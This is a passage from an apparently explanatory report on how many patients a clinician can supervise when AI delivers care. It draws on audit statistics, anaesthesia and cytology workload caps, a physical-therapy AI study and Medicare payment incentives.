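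The doctors agreed moderately well on whether the system had been right to call in a human, but not at all on whether it had dealt with the main safety risks. The test didn't examine how many patients a doctor could supervise this way. In the main benchmark results, all the agents ran on the same underlying model, so they may miss the same problems, just as five runs of one model repeated the same mistakes on the liver records.

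### What an error-free sample can show

However a service picks the cases to accept, it needs an audit to find out how many of them are wrong. Suppose that a share p of accepted cases contain an error. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

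If an audit of 250 cases finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1.2% (3 divided by 250). With 1,000 error-free cases, that bound falls to 0.3%. A clinic that wants more certainty can use 4.6 instead of 3, which gives 99% confidence and a bound of 1.8% for 250 cases. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the study.

Qiu and colleagues' test is slightly lenient by this standard. Under their formula, a system passes after 52 accepted cases without an error, but the exact calculation requires 59 to show that fewer than 5% are wrong.

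The bound assumes that auditors notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials, where researchers who see no side effects must first ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If auditors notice only a share d of errors, the bound becomes 3 / (n × d). If d is 30%, finding no errors in 1,000 audits shows only that the error rate is below 1%.

The bound also rises with each error found:

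| Errors found | 250 audits | 1,000 audits | 1,000 audits, if auditors notice half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A low overall error rate can hide a dangerous one in a small group. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to separate age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 1,000 audited cases include 50 children and no errors, the error rate among children could still be about 6%. A clinic concerned about errors involving children, or one drug, has to deliberately sample more of those cases.

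The bound depends on the number of audits, not the share of cases audited. The clinic with 4,000 patients accepts about 40 cases a day, so auditing 5% gives two a day. It would take 125 working days to reach 250 audits and about two years to reach 1,000. A national service that accepted 10,000 cases a day would reach 1,000 audits in two days at the same rate. A fixed percentage, such as the 5–10% in Utah's plan, can therefore be far too small for one service and more than enough for another.

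When the company updates the model, the count of audits should start again, because the earlier audits describe a different system. If updates came every three months, the small clinic would complete about 126 audits of each version and could never show that the error rate was below 2.4%. Clinics that use the same version could pool their audits, but only for similar patients. A change to the threshold also requires a new sample, because cases that clinicians used to review would now go unreviewed.

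### Measuring detection in a running service

A clinic can measure the detection rate by planting cases with known errors. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues shows that this is possible in a working clinic. All 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part but didn't know which cases were planted. The researchers gave old mammograms fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers, attached suitable histories and blocked any official report. They told a radiologist that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case before being told.

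The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so they must have made up only one or two in every hundred mammograms. Evans and colleagues found the process laborious but suggested that hospitals could make it a routine audit.

The radiologists detected 70% of the fifty planted cancers, but with so few cancers, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. Each radiologist saw about eight test cases, around half of them with cancer, which is far too few to judge one person. A clinic could use planted errors to check its whole service, but disciplining a doctor for missing two would be unfair.

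Announced tests are easier to organise. Each test set in *Radiologist Self-training* has 60 mammograms, a third of them with cancer, and readers get feedback at the end. But the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues did much better in the laboratory than in the clinic, so a clinic that relied on announced tests could greatly overestimate its detection rate.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* argues that nobody could deceive professional radiologists with planted cases in a real clinic, so participants in its experiments were told about the extra targets. The consent that Evans and colleagues obtained largely answers this objection, because a doctor can agree to a testing programme without knowing which cases are planted.

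The other objection is that planted cases may not help. The experiments replaced a second reader with extra targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling images with targets from clear ones. In the first experiment, they also took 23 seconds instead of 14 to decide that an image was clear. These results are a reason to keep the second reader, but they matter less to a clinic that plants a few errors only to measure its detection rate.

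Planted cases could also put real patients at risk. If the block on fictitious refills failed, one could reach a pharmacy. A doctor handling a convincing fake emergency keeps real patients waiting, and a doctor who suspects a test may respond more slowly to a real emergency. Clinics should therefore use invented patients, never a real patient's draft with an error added, and test crisis alerts in announced drills.

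A blind second review can measure missed errors without using invented patients. Another clinician reads a random sample of cases without seeing the AI system's answer or the first clinician's decision. If the second clinician finds 40 errors and the first had caught 20 of them, the first clinician's detection rate is about 50%. This estimate is probably too high, because both people tend to miss the same difficult errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites research in which a second searcher often missed the same targets as the first. Second reviews also take a lot of clinician time. At 12 minutes each, 250 reviews take 50 hours.

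Neither method shows what happened to the patients whose cases nobody read. To find out, the clinic has to phone a sample of them or check their records for emergency visits, new diagnoses and deaths. Breast screening programmes similarly count cancers that appear after a clear mammogram. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* used such follow-up in a simulation with 18,421 mammograms. Two radiologists had read each mammogram and found 68 of 105 cancers. With AI sorting the cases, the simulated programme found 100 and needed 11,245 readings instead of 36,842.

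On those figures, each radiologist could cover about three times as many women. But a simulation can't show how carefully radiologists would read if they knew software had already removed the easy cases. Follow-up also takes time and misses patients who seek care elsewhere. Since the score puts the lowest-risk patients in the unread group, a lower rate of harm there doesn't prove that skipping the review was safe.

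### Raising or lowering the ratio

A clinic can combine these measurements into a procedure for changing its supervision ratio:

1. Before launch, set the highest acceptable rate of serious errors among accepted cases, the lowest acceptable detection rate, the longest acceptable wait and the number of audits.
2. Start with full review. Use those cases to choose a threshold, then test it on other cases from the same clinic.
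3. Accept a small share of cases unread, or give each clinician a few more patients. Don't do both at once, because it would then be hard to tell which change had caused a problem.
4. At the new workload, audit a random sample of accepted cases, plant errors among both the audits and the ordinary reviews, and follow up some of the patients nobody reviewed.
5. Take another step only if every result is within its limit.
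6. Go back to the last ratio that passed after a serious error or a failed test. After a model update or a major change in the kind of patients, return to full review until the new system has passed.

Suppose the limit in step 1 is 1% and the auditors catch 35 of 50 planted errors. Their detection rate could be as low as 56%, in which case the clinic would need about 540 audits to show that it meets the limit if they find no errors, or about 850 if they find one. At two audits a day, 540 would take more than a year, so the small clinic should do many more audits per day during each trial step. At 20 a day, it would finish in 27 working days.

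A rule that any error reverses the change may be too strict for large audits. If one accepted case in 1,000 contains an error, an audit of 1,000 cases has a 63% chance of including at least one. Allowing up to three errors in 2,600 cases gives the same 0.3% upper bound on the error rate as allowing none in 1,000, and it raises this service's chance of passing from 37% to about 74%. Auditing the extra 1,600 cases would take about 160 hours at six minutes each. A death or serious injury should still stop the expansion at once, even if the number of errors is within the limit.

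Lowering the ratio is also harder than raising it. A doctor with 4,000 patients who has to return to full review faces 80 reviews a day, or eight hours of work in a six-hour day. Before expanding, the clinic should arrange for other clinicians to take some of those reviews, or be ready to limit how many AI sessions patients can start.

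## Studies that link the ratio to patient outcomes

Studies that compare patients' outcomes at different ratios could help a clinic that raises its ratio step by step choose where to start, but nearly all of them concern human teams. So far, we have found only one study in which a working service raised the number of patients per clinician while AI took over part of the job.

### One anaesthesiologist and several operating rooms

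Anaesthesia is the closest human equivalent to supervising care delivered by AI. In the most common US arrangement, a nurse anaesthetist or a doctor in training stays with each patient throughout the operation, while an anaesthesiologist, a fully trained doctor, directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once. As with AI, the supervising doctor doesn't deliver the care from minute to minute but has to be free when something goes wrong.

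*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager and colleagues, 2022) tested whether patients did worse when one anaesthesiologist covered more operations at once. It compared 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. Nearly all of the supervised staff were nurse anaesthetists.

Burns and colleagues worked out the overlap from the times at which anaesthesiologists signed in and out of each operation. In their example, the doctor spends 12 minutes of a two-hour operation covering two operations, 60 minutes covering three and 48 minutes covering four. The average, weighted by time, is

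(12 × 2 + 60 × 3 + 48 × 4) / 120 = 3.3

They then matched operations at different ratios on the patient's age, weight and health, the type and length of the operation, the hospital and several other factors. A bad outcome meant death within 30 days or a complication in any of six groups, such as heart problems, bleeding or infection.

| Operations covered at once, on average | Number of patients | Bad outcomes, unadjusted | Bad outcomes, adjusted |
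|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,555 | 4.88% | 5.48% |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 5.06% (reference) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.23% | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.74% | 5.75% |

Bad outcomes were 0.69 percentage points more common among patients whose anaesthesiologist covered three to four operations than in the reference group. This is a relative increase of 14%, or about one more patient in every 145 operations. When the anaesthesiologist covered two to three operations, the increase was 0.19 points, or about one more patient in every 530.

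These differences are small for any one patient. But Burns and colleagues say a major medical centre typically performs 100,000 operations a year, and at that volume a difference of 0.69 percentage points would mean 690 more patients with bad outcomes. They also say hospitals should weigh the risk against the efficiency and access that overlap makes possible. A hospital that can't recruit more anaesthesiologists might have to cancel operations to lower its ratio.

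The 14% rise in the main comparison is for deaths and complications combined, and complications were much more common. Across all the groups, 2,607 patients (0.45%) died within 30 days. If deaths alone had also risen by 14%, there would have been only about a 50% chance of detecting it, even with groups this large.

### Whether overlap caused the complications

The University of Michigan's press release about the study, *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, says that covering more operations "led to" more complications and deaths. The paper reports only an association, because nobody assigned the anaesthesiologists' workloads at random.

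Burns and colleagues report that hospitals tended to give the busiest anaesthesiologists healthier patients and lower-risk operations, which probably makes the effect of overlap look smaller than it is. If the adjustment didn't fully correct for this, the true harm would be greater than 14%.

Other biases could exaggerate the difference. On days when anaesthesiologists are stretched, surgeons and ward nurses may be too, and the study couldn't measure their workload. Suppose the risk of a bad outcome doubles on such days. If those days accounted for 10% of operations in the reference group and 25% in the busiest group, they would explain the whole difference.

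The results for patients whose anaesthesiologist covered only one operation are a further reason for caution. This group had the lowest rate of bad outcomes before adjustment and the second highest after it. Taken literally, the adjusted figures would mean that a doctor supervises two operations more safely than one, which is hard to believe. Burns and colleagues suggest that hospitals use the one-to-one ratio both for high-risk patients and on quiet days. The adjustment changed this group's rate by 0.6 points, almost as much as the 0.69-point difference between the reference group and the busiest group.

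An average also doesn't show how many operations a doctor covers at the busiest moments. If a doctor covers four operations for the first hour and one for the second, the average is 2.5. The doctor is most likely to be needed at particular moments, such as when a patient is being put under anesthesia or when staff remove the breathing tube. Burns and colleagues cite a simulation in which more overlap between operations made lapses in supervision more likely. A daily average of AI sessions per clinician would have the same weakness.

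*Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed* (2024), a narrative review, argues that hospitals need more anaesthesia staff to avoid idle operating rooms than to limit risk to patients. If so, a hospital with enough doctors to run its operating rooms on time would usually have enough to keep patients safe. The same could be true of an AI clinic that promises very short waits, but only for errors that the doctor notices.

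Sachin Kheterpal, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Michigan release that one anaesthesiologist can cover four rooms but should do so only when staff think it is safe. His hospital rarely assigns four. Covering more than four is uncommon in the United States, so the study can't show what would happen at the much higher ratios AI companies have in mind.

### Studies that found no link

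Some studies of anaesthesia staffing found no effect on patients, but they did not measure the supervision ratio. *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time* covered 15,084 cases and found no significant differences in complications or deaths between anaesthesiologists working alone and supervised teams. If complications were about as common as in the study by Burns and colleagues, a study of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.69 percentage points, even with two equal groups.

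*Towards National Surgical Surveillance in the UK*, a pilot study of National Health Service hospitals, found no consistent relationship between the number of consultant anaesthetists and deaths after surgery. A hospital's total number of consultants doesn't show how many operations each one supervised, so this is weak evidence against a limit.

Several intensive care studies measured patients per doctor, so they offer a more direct comparison. Their results conflict, according to the summary in *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria*. In a French study by Neuraz and colleagues, mortality during a shift was twice as high when doctors had more than 14 patients as when they had fewer than eight. Gershengorn and colleagues found that the ratio was linked to mortality in the United Kingdom, but not in Australia and New Zealand. In the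 United States, Kahn and colleagues found no link across 29 intensive care units.

The earlier studies used averaged ratios, which may have made their results less clear. The countries may also differ in which other staff care for the patients. A doctor with 14 patients and experienced nurses could well miss less than a doctor with eight patients and too few nurses.

*Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes* (Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of a study of 87,000 operations, some of which overlapped with the surgeon's other work. The study didn't record what that other work was or how experienced the assisting staff were. A senior trainee can do much of an operation with little help, so two surgeons with the same overlap may have very different amounts to supervise. When AI delivers the care, the system's error rate is equivalent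 to the trainee's skill, and a study that reported only the ratio would omit it.

### What carries over from human teams

Research on nurses also links higher ratios to worse outcomes. Burns and colleagues cite several studies in which hospitals with more patients per nurse had more deaths, adverse events and "failure to rescue" (deaths after a complication).

These results are a poor guide to how many patients a clinician can supervise when AI delivers the care. A nurse with eight patients instead of four has half as much time to monitor each one, and also half as much time to give them medicines, help them move and clean their wounds. Some of the extra deaths may therefore come from missed care. An AI system doesn't shorten its interviews when its supervisor takes on more patients, so each patient loses only some of the supervisor's checking.

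Failure to rescue is the most relevant of these outcomes because it depends partly on whether someone notices that a patient is getting worse. But the nurse also has to act at the bedside, while a clinician supervising a chatbot usually has to rely on the patient or other staff to act.

Anaesthesia avoids part of this problem because the nurse anaesthetist stays with the patient whatever the doctor's workload, and can recognise trouble, begin treatment and call for help. An AI system may not recognise its own mistake, and then it won't call the doctor. That argues for fewer AI sessions per doctor than operations. But some AI errors leave more time to step in, which argues for more sessions. An error in a routine prescription renewal may take weeks to do harm, while a patient who can't breathe needs help within minutes. A clinic can't use either difference to calculate one ratio from the other.

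Studies of AI supervision, like those of nurse staffing, can mislead if they compare hospitals that differ in other ways. Hospitals with more nurses may also have more money, newer equipment or better managers. A law that requires some hospitals to hire more nurses, but not other similar hospitals, allows a fairer comparison. If a US state capped the number of AI sessions per clinician, researchers could make the same kind of comparison, as long as they had outcome data from before the cap.

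### From 57 to 129 patients per physical therapist

*Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care* (Areias, Janela and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the Sword Health study that Costa summarised for the company. The patients had chronic muscle or joint pain and did exercises at home for up to 12 weeks, guided by a tablet and motion tracking. A physical therapist chose each patient's exercises, followed their progress remotely and adjusted the programme.

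In the second of two groups, a machine learning tool helped with the adjustments. The company had trained it mainly on therapists' earlier decisions. It used data from each session to suggest changes, such as a new exercise, along with the reasons for them. The therapist accepted or rejected each suggestion, a form of sign-off before release. When the tool wasn't accurate enough to make a suggestion, it prompted the therapist to decide without it.

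| | Without the AI tool | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | June 2020 to June 2022 | November 2022 to July 2023 |
| Patients | 12,103 | 24,083 |
| Patients per therapist | 57 | 129 |
| Pain fell by at least 30% | 63% | 64% |
| Completed the programme | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Contacts from therapist, per patient | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| Adverse events caused by the programme | 83 (0.69%) | 140 (0.58%) |

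With the tool, therapists took on 2.3 times as many patients, and patients' pain improved just as often. Anxiety scores fell by about the same amount in both groups. Depression scores fell by 4.0 points with the tool and 4.7 without it. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but it favored the lower ratio.

Therapists also contacted each patient more often. With 129 patients instead of 57, each therapist would have made more than three times as many contacts overall. Areias and colleagues suggest that the tool freed time by cutting administrative work, but they didn't measure how long any task took, so the study has no figure for minutes per review to use in the capacity formula.

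The two groups differed in more than the tool and the ratio. The tablet software went from version 1.0 to 2.4, and the first group enrolled during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have led more patients to drop out. Areias and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, weight and employment, but adjusting for patient characteristics can't remove the effect of better software.

The study also had no group in which therapists had 129 patients each without the AI tool. Areias and colleagues say including one would have been unethical. It also lacked a group with the tool and 57 patients per therapist, which would not have raised that objection and would have been more useful to a clinic choosing a ratio. Without that group, readers can't rule out that the tool improved patients' results while the higher ratio worsened them by about the same amount.

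### Whether the study could have detected harm

Areias and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,702 patients to compare pain between the groups, but they did not calculate a sample size for harm. The study included 36,186 patients, enough to provide some information about common adverse events. Without adjustment, the counts in the table are consistent with anything from a 35% fall in the adverse event rate to an 11% rise. If the counts are complete, a large increase is unlikely.

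The event records may be incomplete, because patients had to report most problems to their therapist. A therapist with 129 patients might easily record a smaller share of them. If therapists in the second group recorded a 15% smaller share of events than those in the first, the true rates would be the same in both groups. If they recorded a 35% smaller share, the true rate would be about 30% higher in the second group.

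The study was far too small to detect rare, serious harm. If the higher ratio doubled the rate of such harm from one to two patients in 10,000, the lower-ratio group would have about one case and the higher-ratio group about five. Even if all six cases occurred in the higher-ratio group, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant, because that group had twice as many patients.

Adverse events are also an incomplete measure of missed AI errors. If the tool kept suggesting exercises that were too easy and the therapist approved them, the patient would recover more slowly but have no adverse event to report. The company regularly compared the tool's suggestions with therapists' own decisions, but the results don't show how often therapists rejected a suggestion or how many bad ones they approved. The ratio was a monthly average across the service, so the study can't show whether patients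 of the busiest therapists did worse.

Seven of the nine authors list Sword Health email addresses, and the company benefits if each therapist can treat more patients. The study is still reasonable evidence that a service like this one can run at about 129 patients per therapist without an obvious loss of benefit. It provides little evidence about riskier kinds of care, because the company excluded people with signs of serious disease and fewer than 1% of patients had an adverse event caused by the programme at either ratio.

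Searches found no other AI programme in chronic disease, remote monitoring or any other field that varied the number of patients per clinician and compared patient outcomes, though one may exist. Segall and colleagues randomly varied the patient load in their telemetry trial, but the patient who had the emergency was simulated.

### A trial that varies the load

A study plan published by the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma (AAST) would use natural swings in workload. Each day, hospitals would divide the number of patients on a service by the number of senior surgeons covering it. Researchers would then compare busy and quiet periods at the same hospital, mainly by how long patients stay. This removes the effect of lasting differences between hospitals, but a surge in patients also strains nurses and beds, so longer stays could not be attributed to the surgeons' workload alone.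 An AI service would have a similar problem during a flu outbreak, when its doctors would have more cases to review and its patients would be sicker.

A service could separate the effect of the load from the effects of these other changes by randomly assigning some doctors to review 20 AI consultations a day and others to review 40. Both groups would use the same version of the AI system, which would avoid the main weakness of the Sword Health study. Software would also assign patients at random, so that busier doctors don't get easier cases.

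The researchers would plant errors at the same rate in both groups, such as one in every 50 cases. If they instead gave every doctor one planted error a day, errors would be twice as common among the doctors with 20 cases. The busier doctors might then miss more simply because a smaller share of their cases contained errors.

A study would need about 760 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that doctors catch. That would take 38 doctors per group with 20 planted errors each, and the doctors with the lighter load would need 50 working days to see their 20. This estimate assumes a modest correlation of 0.05 between results from the same doctor, because some doctors are more careful than others. If every error were independent, about 390 per group would be enough.

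The trial would also have to follow the real patients, because a fall in the detection rate doesn't show how many people it hurts. If a patient was harmed, reviewers who didn't know the doctor's workload could judge whether a missed error was the cause. The group with the lighter load would review 38,000 cases in 50 days. If doctors differed little, that might be enough to detect a doubling of serious harm from one to two in 1,000, which takes about 23,500 cases per group. Detecting a doubling from one to two in 10,000 would take about 235,000 cases per group, which the doctors with the lighter load would need more than 300 working days to review.

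A service that has already decided to double its doctors' workload could run such a trial with little added risk by choosing at random which doctors make the change first. A third group with 60 cases a day would help show where detection starts to fall. With 38 doctors in each group, the trial would need 114, so smaller services would have to run it together.

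## Laws, payment and liability that set the number

Few regulators have waited for a trial like this before setting a limit. US rules already cap how many slides one person can screen and how many operations or trainees one doctor can oversee, but regulators offered little evidence for these limits.

### Caps on human work

| Who | Limit | Unit | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who screens cell samples for cancer | 100 in 24 hours, over at least 8 hours | Slides | Expert consensus |
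| Anaesthesiologist directing other staff | 4 at once | Operations | None in the rule |
| Teaching doctor in primary care | 4 at once | Residents (doctors in training) | None in the rule |

The limit on residents, like state caps on nurse practitioners and physician assistants, counts the people a doctor supervises. It restricts the number of patients only because each of those people can see only so many. If each resident sees two patients an hour, a doctor supervising four residents has at most eight cases an hour to discuss. One AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a limit of four AI systems per doctor would not restrict the number of patients. A cap on AI care would have to count sessions, reviews or patients.

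The anaesthesia limit comes with duties that the anaesthesiologist must perform for every patient. CMS's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022) makes them conditions for payment by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The anaesthesiologist must examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan, take part in its most demanding stages (including putting the patient under and waking them up), make sure qualified staff do the rest, check progress often, stay available for emergencies and provide any care needed afterwards. Since the doctor can't take part in these stages for two patients at once, the duties may keep the number below four on a busy morning.

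Medicare lets a doctor oversee anesthesia for more than four operations at once, but it pays much less for each. Under the policy that CMS (2009) described, a doctor directing two to four at once earns half the usual fee for each operation. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that handles Medicare claims, classes anything above four as "medical supervision", for which Medicare pays three units per operation, plus one more if the doctor was present when the patient was put under anesthesia.

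If a two-hour operation is worth 13 units to a doctor who does the anaesthesia alone, directing two such operations also pays 13 units, and directing four pays 26. Supervising five pays at most 20. The doctor would have to supervise at least seven to earn more than from directing four, and with seven would have to be present at the start of at least six. The payment rule therefore encourages doctors to take on up to four operations and discourages them from taking on more. However, the study by Burns and colleagues found more complications among patients whose anaesthesiologist covered three to four operations, which is within the limit.

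The limit of four residents is part of an exception to Medicare's payment rules. Medicare normally pays for a visit with a resident only if a teaching doctor is present for the key part. Under the exception, residents in primary care clinics with more than six months of training can handle simpler visits without the teaching doctor in the room. The doctor must stay close by, have no other responsibilities at the time, and review the history, examination, diagnosis and tests with the resident during or immediately after each visit.

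The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Recommendations for the Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (MPFS)* (2026) explains why Medicare made the exception. Requiring a doctor in the room at every visit would have made it harder for residents to build relationships with their patients, and the lost payments would have endangered the training programmes' finances. These reasons support relaxing supervision but don't explain why the limit is four.

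### When a machine speeds up each slide

Cytology, the study of cells under a microscope, shows what can happen to a workload cap when software takes over part of the work. In a Pap test, a screener called a cytotechnologist looks for abnormal cervical cells that could become cancer. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the cap to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on "Pap mills", where screeners had an incentive to rush. A 1988 federal law then set the maximum at 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours. Someone who screens for four hours may therefore look at only 50 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes.

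Gutierrez (2016), in *Cytology Workload Issues*, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation, attributes the figure of 100 to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that the numbers had no scientific backing. PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the United Kingdom and 25 to 50 in Italy.

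In 2003 the FDA approved an imaging system that picks out 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to check. The screener can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest if those areas look normal, but must review the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. The FDA doubled the limit to 200 slides a day for this system and later set a limit of 170 for a competitor's system.

The evidence for 200 slides a day was weak. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) point out in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* that the approval trial had only eight screeners. Its top daily rate of 320 slides was the fastest hour's count multiplied by eight. The trial also scaled up the count of another screener, who averaged 4.5 hours of work a day, to 230 slides for a full day, so nobody had kept up either pace for eight hours.

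Laboratories and inspectors also disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. In 2010 the FDA settled on half a slide for the selected areas alone, one for a full manual review, and one and a half for both. The limit went back to 100, in these new units. If a share f of slides needs a full review after the selected areas, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, so the most a screener can do in a day is

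slides allowed = 100 / (0.5 + f)

A screener who reviews the whole slide in 25% of cases can screen up to 133 slides a day. The maximum rises to 167 if the screener does so in 10% of cases, and to 200 if they never look beyond the selected areas. The formula measures time reasonably well, but it also gives the highest maximum to screeners who review the whole slide least often.

Elsheikh and colleagues studied the effect of faster work on three screeners in an Indiana laboratory. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and aimed for about 15% more than that for the last two. Their average rose from 88 slides a day to 118, partly because they went over fewer whole slides (20.1% instead of 25.2%). They reported abnormal cells on 8.3% of slides instead of 10.4%. Colleagues rechecked every slide, and the share of known abnormalities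 that the screeners had missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

Under the FDA's counting rule, 118 slides with a 20.1% rate of full review count as about 83 slides. The screeners spent an average of 6.7 hours a day at the microscope, so their limit was about 84. Accuracy therefore appears to have fallen while the average workload was just within the limit.

The study is small, and because its phases ran in a fixed order, the screeners may also have been more tired by the end. Its published counts for the last phase don't agree. The combined figures list 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which would be 9.7% rather than 8.3%. The three screeners' individual counts add up to 267, or 8.6%. The fall from 10.4% is statistically significant with 267 abnormal slides but not with 300.

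The rise in missed abnormalities, from 11 to 21, also rests on small numbers and falls just short of statistical significance by the usual test. Elsheikh and colleagues note that rechecking finds only about 30% of misses, and that tripling both counts would make the result highly significant. But tripling the counts adds no evidence, because they didn't observe those extra misses.

Other studies support the general pattern. In a literature review for a federal advisory committee, Elsheikh (2012) found that imaging consistently helped screeners detect more high-grade abnormalities at 60 to 103 slides a day, counting each slide as one. Above 100 slides a day, they could detect fewer. Elsheikh also reports that in most missed cases, the abnormality appeared in at least one of the areas the machine had selected, but the screener failed to recognise it.

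The American Society of Cytopathology responded with stricter recommendations, published in CAP Today. They include an average of no more than 70 counted slides a day across the laboratory and no more than seven hours of screening. They also call for full review of at least 15% of slides or twice the rate of abnormal results, whichever is higher. This minimum removes much of the incentive to do fewer full reviews, which a lower cap alone wouldn't do.

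### The newest system and the half-slide rule

Hologic, which makes the 2003 imaging system, now sells an AI system that shows screeners a gallery of the cells most likely to matter. In *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, the company advertises that each AI-guided review counts as half a slide. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, screeners took 70 seconds per case, compared with 138 on the older system.

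Counting a case as half a slide allows 144 seconds to review it, about twice what a review now takes. If regulators changed the weight to match the current review time, the cap would rise to about 410 cases a day. That might be safe if the gallery makes abnormal cells easy to recognise. But we can't tell from review time alone, because a quick review could mean either that the work has become easier or that the screener is checking less.

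*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared workloads at a large Texas laboratory before and after it adopted the system. Cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day. Six of the eight screeners tracked individually averaged more than 100 cases a day afterwards, which the half-slide rule makes possible.

The laboratory reported slightly more abnormal results than before, so the study shows no sign of the drop that Elsheikh and colleagues found. But nobody checked the results against biopsies, so some of the extra findings may have been false alarms. Four of the eight screeners were new to the job and might have become faster even without the AI system. One of the five authors works for Hologic.

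The daily load of pathologists, who confirm abnormal results, increased even more, from 24.5 cases each to 47.3. The federal cap applies to pathologists only when they screen slides themselves, not when they confirm a screener's findings. A cap on AI consultations could fail in the same way if it covered the doctor who signs off routine cases but not the specialist who receives the difficult ones.

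Gutierrez proposed giving each screener their own weights, which the imaging system would update from their speed over the previous two to four weeks. This would fit the limit to the person and the equipment. But a screener who sped up by checking less would get a higher limit, so the weights would also need to reflect accuracy. Gutierrez also suggested keeping the weights within a set range, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

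### Rules for AI care

Rules written for AI care don't seem to set a comparable number. Scult and colleagues report that Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws restricting or banning AI chatbots in mental health care, and they expect stricter regulation in New York too. They also mention 2025 APA guidance calling for substantive oversight by clinicians.

A ban on AI-delivered therapy sets the permitted number of clients at zero, whereas a rule that a licensed therapist must approve everything the AI system produces would allow any number of clients per therapist. Scult and colleagues oppose such full review, but they have an interest in the question because their company would benefit from a law that allowed selective review.

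Utah's negotiated agreement with Doctronic sets how much doctors must review, but not how many renewals one doctor may handle. The state can change the agreement quickly as results come in. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's own findings. Within months, the state had published results and started an independent review. But an agreement binds only the company that signs it, so each new company could negotiate different terms.

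The EU's AI Act applies the same human oversight duty to many kinds of high-risk system and sets no limit on cases per clinician. A hospital could argue that a doctor with 500 reviews a day can still understand, override and stop the system, as Article 14 requires. A regulator could reply that nobody can do so in practice with 30 seconds per case, but would need evidence about review times or missed errors to prove this.

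### What the payment buys

Without a legal limit, the payment per patient may determine how many patients each clinician supervises. ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model planned to start in July 2026, covers long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, joint and muscle pain, and depression. According to Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors*, it pays organisations a recurring amount for managing a patient's condition, and the amount depends on whether patients' health improves. Organisations don't have to hold a set number of visits to earn the payment.

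Empirical Health puts the payments at $200 to $400 and argues that Medicare deliberately set them too low for organisations that rely mainly on human staff. The company is developing AI for heart health, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its figures may not match Medicare's final rates. As a rough estimate, if these are yearly payments per patient and a doctor works 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour, the doctor would need 750 to 1,500 patients to cover the $300,000 cost. If half of the income went on software, equipment and other staff, the doctor would need twice as many.

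The argument is convincing when clinicians deliver the care. Guided internet therapy takes a therapist a median of 146 minutes per client, which at an illustrative $75 an hour costs $183, almost all of a $200 payment. Supervision is much cheaper. If a patient has five AI encounters a year and a doctor spends six minutes reviewing each, full review takes half an hour and costs $75 at $150 an hour. Even at the lower payment rate of $200, the organisation would have $125 left for everything else. Organisations may therefore have to use software for most of the care, but the payment alone doesn't force them to stop reviewing what the software does.

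They would still have a strong incentive to review less. With 2,000 patients, cutting each review from six minutes to three would save 500 hours, or $75,000, a year. Paying for outcomes should discourage this if missed errors worsen the measured outcomes, but rare errors hardly affect those measurements. If two patients in 2,000 suffered serious harm from a wrong dose, the organisation's average blood pressure results would look almost the same.

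Paying doctors a fixed fee per review would create a different problem, because it would give them a reason to hurry. Moriarty recalls that before 1988, some laboratories put similar pressure on screeners by paying them by the case or setting quotas of more than 200 slides a day, all examined by hand. Medicare's anaesthesia rules partly avoid this problem by paying much less per case when a doctor supervises more than four at once. Medicare could also pay less per review of AI care once a doctor exceeded a set number an hour, but it would first need evidence about where quality starts to fall.

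### Who takes the blame

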